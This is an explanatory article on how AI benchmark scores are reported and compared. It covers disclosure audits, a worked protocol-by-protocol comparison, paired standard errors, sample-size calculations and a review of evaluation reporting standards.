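Readers can check a reported gap only if they know how both scores were measured, and they often can't find out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to choose between two published SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model, about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they knew the two tests had used different scaffolds but still couldn't tell which score to cite.

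### How much benchmark papers and databases disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones with fixed questions. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of up to five fields, depending on how fully the paper and its public code described the test.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
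| Benchmark version, task list and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and computing environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers' average is lower than the static benchmarks' because of fields other than scaffold, especially cost, which none of the eight agent papers reported. The paper that reports these averages suggests that the scaffold field is partly responsible, since the static benchmarks don't have it, but leaving that field out lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36.

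The audit is small, and one person did all the scoring in a single pass. It covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well companies describe their tests of new models. It found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that evaluation software should record the settings automatically, because reviewers can't recover settings that weren't recorded.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked a much larger collection of about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Some of these settings may be public but missing from the database, for example if they appear only in a paper's text.

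For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the collection had results from both the developer and an independent evaluator. The independent evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none.

Several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of those cases. Reuel and colleagues apply this 5% threshold to every benchmark regardless of its size. A difference of two questions on a 30-question test like AIME would exceed it, so some of the 94 disagreements are probably due to chance.

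Many researchers also don't report how uncertain their scores are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% smaller than they should be.

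### How to test a reported gap

An evaluator with access to both models can test a reported gap as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the metric and the two protocols before running anything, so that the results can't influence these choices.
2. Find the tasks that both models attempted, and drop the rest.
3. Recompute both scores with the same metric, using the logs of individual attempts.
4. Run both models under each protocol.
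5. Compare the models task by task under each protocol, with an error bar on the difference.
6. Report whether the same model leads both times.

Sometimes step 2 or 3 is enough, and no new runs are needed. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project. They compared the results with the official ones question by question, which revealed problems that the averages would not have shown. On one benchmark, the two sets of results had no questions in common, even though both came from the same HELM recipe. On another, a Pythia model's official responses were empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored slightly higher.

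Step 3 requires a log with at least a task number, an attempt number and a score on each line. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* is one format for such a log. If a developer ran each task 64 times, the log is enough to calculate pass@1, pass@10 or all-10 success. A cons@64 score also requires the submitted answers, because the scores don't show whether two wrong attempts gave the same answer. If the log contains the full responses, the evaluator can fix a faulty answer extractor and rescore them without running the model again.

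Batzner and colleagues give an example from another metric, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 with one script and 8.79 with another. Both scripts calculated the same total loss, but one divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. Anyone with the total and the two counts can convert one figure into the other.

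Logs can't show how a model would have done with a different prompt, scaffold or token budget, so differences in these require step 4. Suppose that Model A's developer reports 74% under protocol P and Model B's developer reports 70% under protocol Q. An evaluator runs both models on the same 500 tasks under both protocols:

| | Protocol P | Protocol Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% (published) | 66% |
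| Model B | 73% | 70% (published) |
| A's lead | +1 | −4 |

A's published lead of 4 points compares A's score under protocol P (top left cell) with B's score under protocol Q (bottom right cell). If both models are scored under Q, the capability difference is −4 points, and the difference in protocols adds 8. If both are scored under P, the capability difference is +1 point, and the difference in protocols adds 3. The results differ because switching from Q to P raises A's score by 8 points but B's by only 3.

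The evaluator should publish all four scores. An average over the two protocols would put B ahead by 1.5 points and hide the change in order between them. The four scores don't cover every reasonable protocol, so a lead under both P and Q could still disappear under a third.

### The paired standard error

To find out whether the +1 and −4 in the table could be chance, the evaluator compares the models on each task. Let dᵢ be Model A's score on task i minus Model B's score on the same task, and let d̄ be the average of these differences over n tasks. Miller gives the standard error of d̄ as

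paired standard error = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

If each model attempts each task once, dᵢ is 1 when only A succeeds, −1 when only B succeeds, and 0 when they get the same result. Suppose these are the counts behind the table:

| | Protocol P | Protocol Q |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 32 tasks | 30 tasks |
| Only B succeeds | 27 tasks | 50 tasks |
| Same result for both | 441 tasks | 420 tasks |
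| A's lead | +1.0 points | −4.0 points |
| Paired standard error | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 95% interval for A's lead | −2.0 to +4.0 | −7.5 to −0.5 |

B is probably better under Q, and the test found no clear difference under P. Neither result supports the claim that A is better.

Without pairing, the standard error under Q would be 2.9 points and the interval would run from −9.8 to +1.8, so the evaluator would have missed B's lead. The two calculations are related by

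paired SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. It is about 0.64 here. The more the models agree about which tasks are hard, the more pairing helps. Miller recommends that reports comparing several models include these correlations. With r and the two ordinary standard errors, readers can calculate the paired one without seeing any individual results.

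When the models make several attempts at each task, the evaluator should average each model's attempts at a task before taking the difference between models. Treating ten attempts at one task as ten separate tasks makes the error bar too narrow.

Treating related tasks as independent also makes the standard error too small. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that gets a problem wrong in French will often get it wrong in German too. A clustered standard error accounts for this correlation within each group of related questions. On the reading test DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Hacking tasks set on the same simulated network may also need clustered standard errors.

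Miller also shows how to work out in advance how many tasks a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level,

n ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

where V is the variance of dᵢ. In one of Miller's examples, V is 0.44 with a single attempt per task, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,900 tasks. Averaging many attempts removes the randomness in the models' answers and lowers V to 0.11, which reduces the number to 969. On a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More attempts can't lower it much further, because the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

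NIST researchers applied a more elaborate statistical model to 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. For most comparisons between two models, the paired calculation is a good start and takes a few lines of code.

### What the existing standards require

Some standards prescribe the protocol itself. OLMES, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fixes the prompt format, worked examples and scoring rule for a set of multiple-choice benchmarks. It scores each model both by answer letter and by the cloze method, and keeps the better result, so that a weak model doesn't lose points just because it can't handle lettered options. With HELM, one team instead runs many models under shared conditions and publishes the individual responses. Batzner and colleagues could find the empty Pythia responses because HELM had released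 them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what a developer must disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version, the active safeguards and the uncertainty of the score. All the information has to be in the model report, so a link to the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. Under STREAM, developers should also state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose these thresholds before running the test.

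STREAM covers only reporting quality. A developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as the report described it well enough for readers to see the flaws.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports at least partly met up to 11 of the applicable criteria for a single test, and Google's met up to 5. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could improve its reports a lot by copying what its rivals already do. None of the reports fully described how the company had elicited the model's performance, which is the information readers most need to spot a mismatch.

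Every Eval Ever is a file format and a public database for results of all kinds. Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, the metric, and optionally every response. Contributors can leave out whatever they don't know. The database holds both of the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B, 63.7 and 48.8, along with the difference in software. The common format makes missing information easy to see, but 98% of the entries still lack the name of the service or program that ran the model.

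Governments have published more general advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, for voluntary use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and is aimed at independent evaluators. It recommends that evaluators always score every model's output the same way, but decide how far to standardise prompts and settings according to what they want to learn. This is sensible because differences in scoring reveal nothing about the models, while a prompt that suits one model badly can hide what it can do. However, the guide doesn't fully cover agents and leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards, so it is least useful for two kinds of test whose protocols vary a lot.

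The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the standard most closely tied to a law. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must come from what the test is meant to measure, hold outside the test, and be repeatable by other people. Because these requirements don't make companies use the same protocol, two companies could publish valid, reproducible scores that still show a false gap when compared.

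| Standard | Status | Who uses it or is meant to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMES | Published in 2024 | Ai2, for its own open models | No |
| HELM | Public results and software | Stanford, and others who run its software | No |
| STREAM | Version 1, August 2025 | AI developers and reviewers of their reports | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft; comments closed on March 31, 2026 | Evaluators in general | No |
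| International Network's guide | Published in July 2026 | Independent evaluators | No |
| Every Eval Ever | Launched in February 2026; over 200,000 results by May | Volunteers who contribute results | No |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Signatories, which in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law |

The three reports Reed and colleagues examined came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether developers have adopted it. Signing the EU code is also limited evidence, because a company can sign without publishing enough for outsiders to check its evaluations.

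The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can post a score to a model's Hugging Face page, with a link to the full record. This may do more for disclosure than another list of criteria, since readers would find the settings where they look up the score.

### A minimum record for a safety-relevant score

A developer can prevent most false gaps by completing the record below, which is shorter than the full list of 28 STREAM criteria. The last column applies the record to o3's result on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The entries rely on Reed and colleagues' account of OpenAI's report.

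| What to record | o3 on VCT |
|---|---|
| Model, evaluator and date | o3; OpenAI; report of April 16, 2025 |
| Benchmark version and tasks | An early version with slightly different questions from the final one |
| Answer format | Choose the single right option |
| Prompt, tools, attempts, token limits, sampling settings and active safeguards | No complete description |
| Score | 59% |
| Uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval |
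| Other models under the same protocol | o1: 59% |
| Human comparison | Included |
| Result under a second protocol | SecureBio's later test, in which models had to find every right option: o3 44%, o1 35% |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Not concretely specified |
| Example task | None |

OpenAI's test showed no progress from o1 to o3, while SecureBio's showed a 9-point improvement. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI could not have known which format SecureBio would recommend, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. But a reader who took o1's 59% from OpenAI and o3's 44% from SecureBio would conclude that the newer model was much worse at virology.

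Even Reed and colleagues' own analysis contains such a mismatch. They added human experts' scores to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. As they acknowledge below the chart, the experts took VCT in the harder format and Gemini took it in the easier one, so the comparison on that test probably favors Gemini.

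Reports on agent tests need a few more entries. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template includes the scaffold's version, the tools, the stopping rule, the cost and a count of each type of failure. It also includes the container's digest, a code computed from the container's contents, because maintainers can move a label such as "latest" to a different container at any time. Providers can likewise change the model behind a commercial name, so the template includes the date of the run.

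Verma recommends reporting the output limit, the typical and longest response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the stopping rules, so that readers can tell whether the limit distorted the score. Chouldechova and colleagues' analysis implies that reports of attack success rates should also include the judge's error rates for each model.

### Objections

Keeping a record and calculating the statistics take little work, although effort is likely to be the most common complaint about such rules. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agents save their settings after each run. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does the standard calculations from a table of results.

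Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the extra cost of agents, and testing one model on ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds cost $359,000. But an evaluator can check a large gap by rerunning only a random sample of a benchmark's tasks. With Miller's example value of V, about 350 tasks are enough to detect a 10-point difference, and about 90 to detect a 20-point difference. A developer that can't afford even this can still publish its score, but shouldn't claim a lead over a rival that it tested differently.

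A second objection is that some details are dangerous to publish. A question about enhancing a virus could help someone do harm, and publishing any test's questions can spoil the test because they may end up in training data. STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous details if they show them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. They can also publish one example with the sensitive parts removed. Most of the minimum record, including the number of attempts, the token limit and the size of the error bars, isn't sensitive.

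If one institute confirms that company A's secret test was sound and another confirms the same about company B's, these independent statements don't make the two scores comparable. One evaluator with access to the secret tasks has to run both models to get comparable scores.

Standard protocols also suit some models better than others, as the two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The best solution is to publish two scores, one under a common protocol and one with the best elicitation available, and to report how much effort went into the second. With both scores, readers would have seen that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each lead on one, instead of comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2%.

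The second score needs its own rules. The International Network recommends that evaluators try out a few examples by hand, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and calculate the final score only on the remaining 20% to 30%. This prevents them from reporting the luckiest of many tuning attempts. On a small benchmark, though, it makes the final score much less precise. GPQA-Diamond would have only 40 to 59 questions left, and the standard error of a 77% score would rise from 3 points to about 6. The International Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators could use every benchmark question for the final score if they tuned on similar questions from another source.

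Elicitation effort is harder to standardise. Two companies could each report 100 hours of work even though one built the model and the other had never used it before. The number of configurations tried and the money spent are easier to check than hours, and a large difference in either is a reason to distrust the ranking.

The last objection is that developers will tune their models to the standard. A company that knows the exact prompt and scaffold can train its model on that format and score higher without making the model more capable. Disclosure rules have a milder version of this problem, because a company can fill in every field with vague text. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing general questions with specific ones. For example, a reviewer can ask whether anyone independently checked the answer key instead of asking how the developer built the test.

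Changing the protocol regularly makes tuning harder but prevents comparisons over time, unless the evaluator runs some models under both the old and new versions. A safeguard that takes less work is to keep a second protocol private and run it on a sample of the tasks. If a model's lead shrinks sharply when the prompt wording or tool order changes, the developer may have tuned it to the public version. The model might instead just be sensitive to such changes, but either way the public score overstates its lead.
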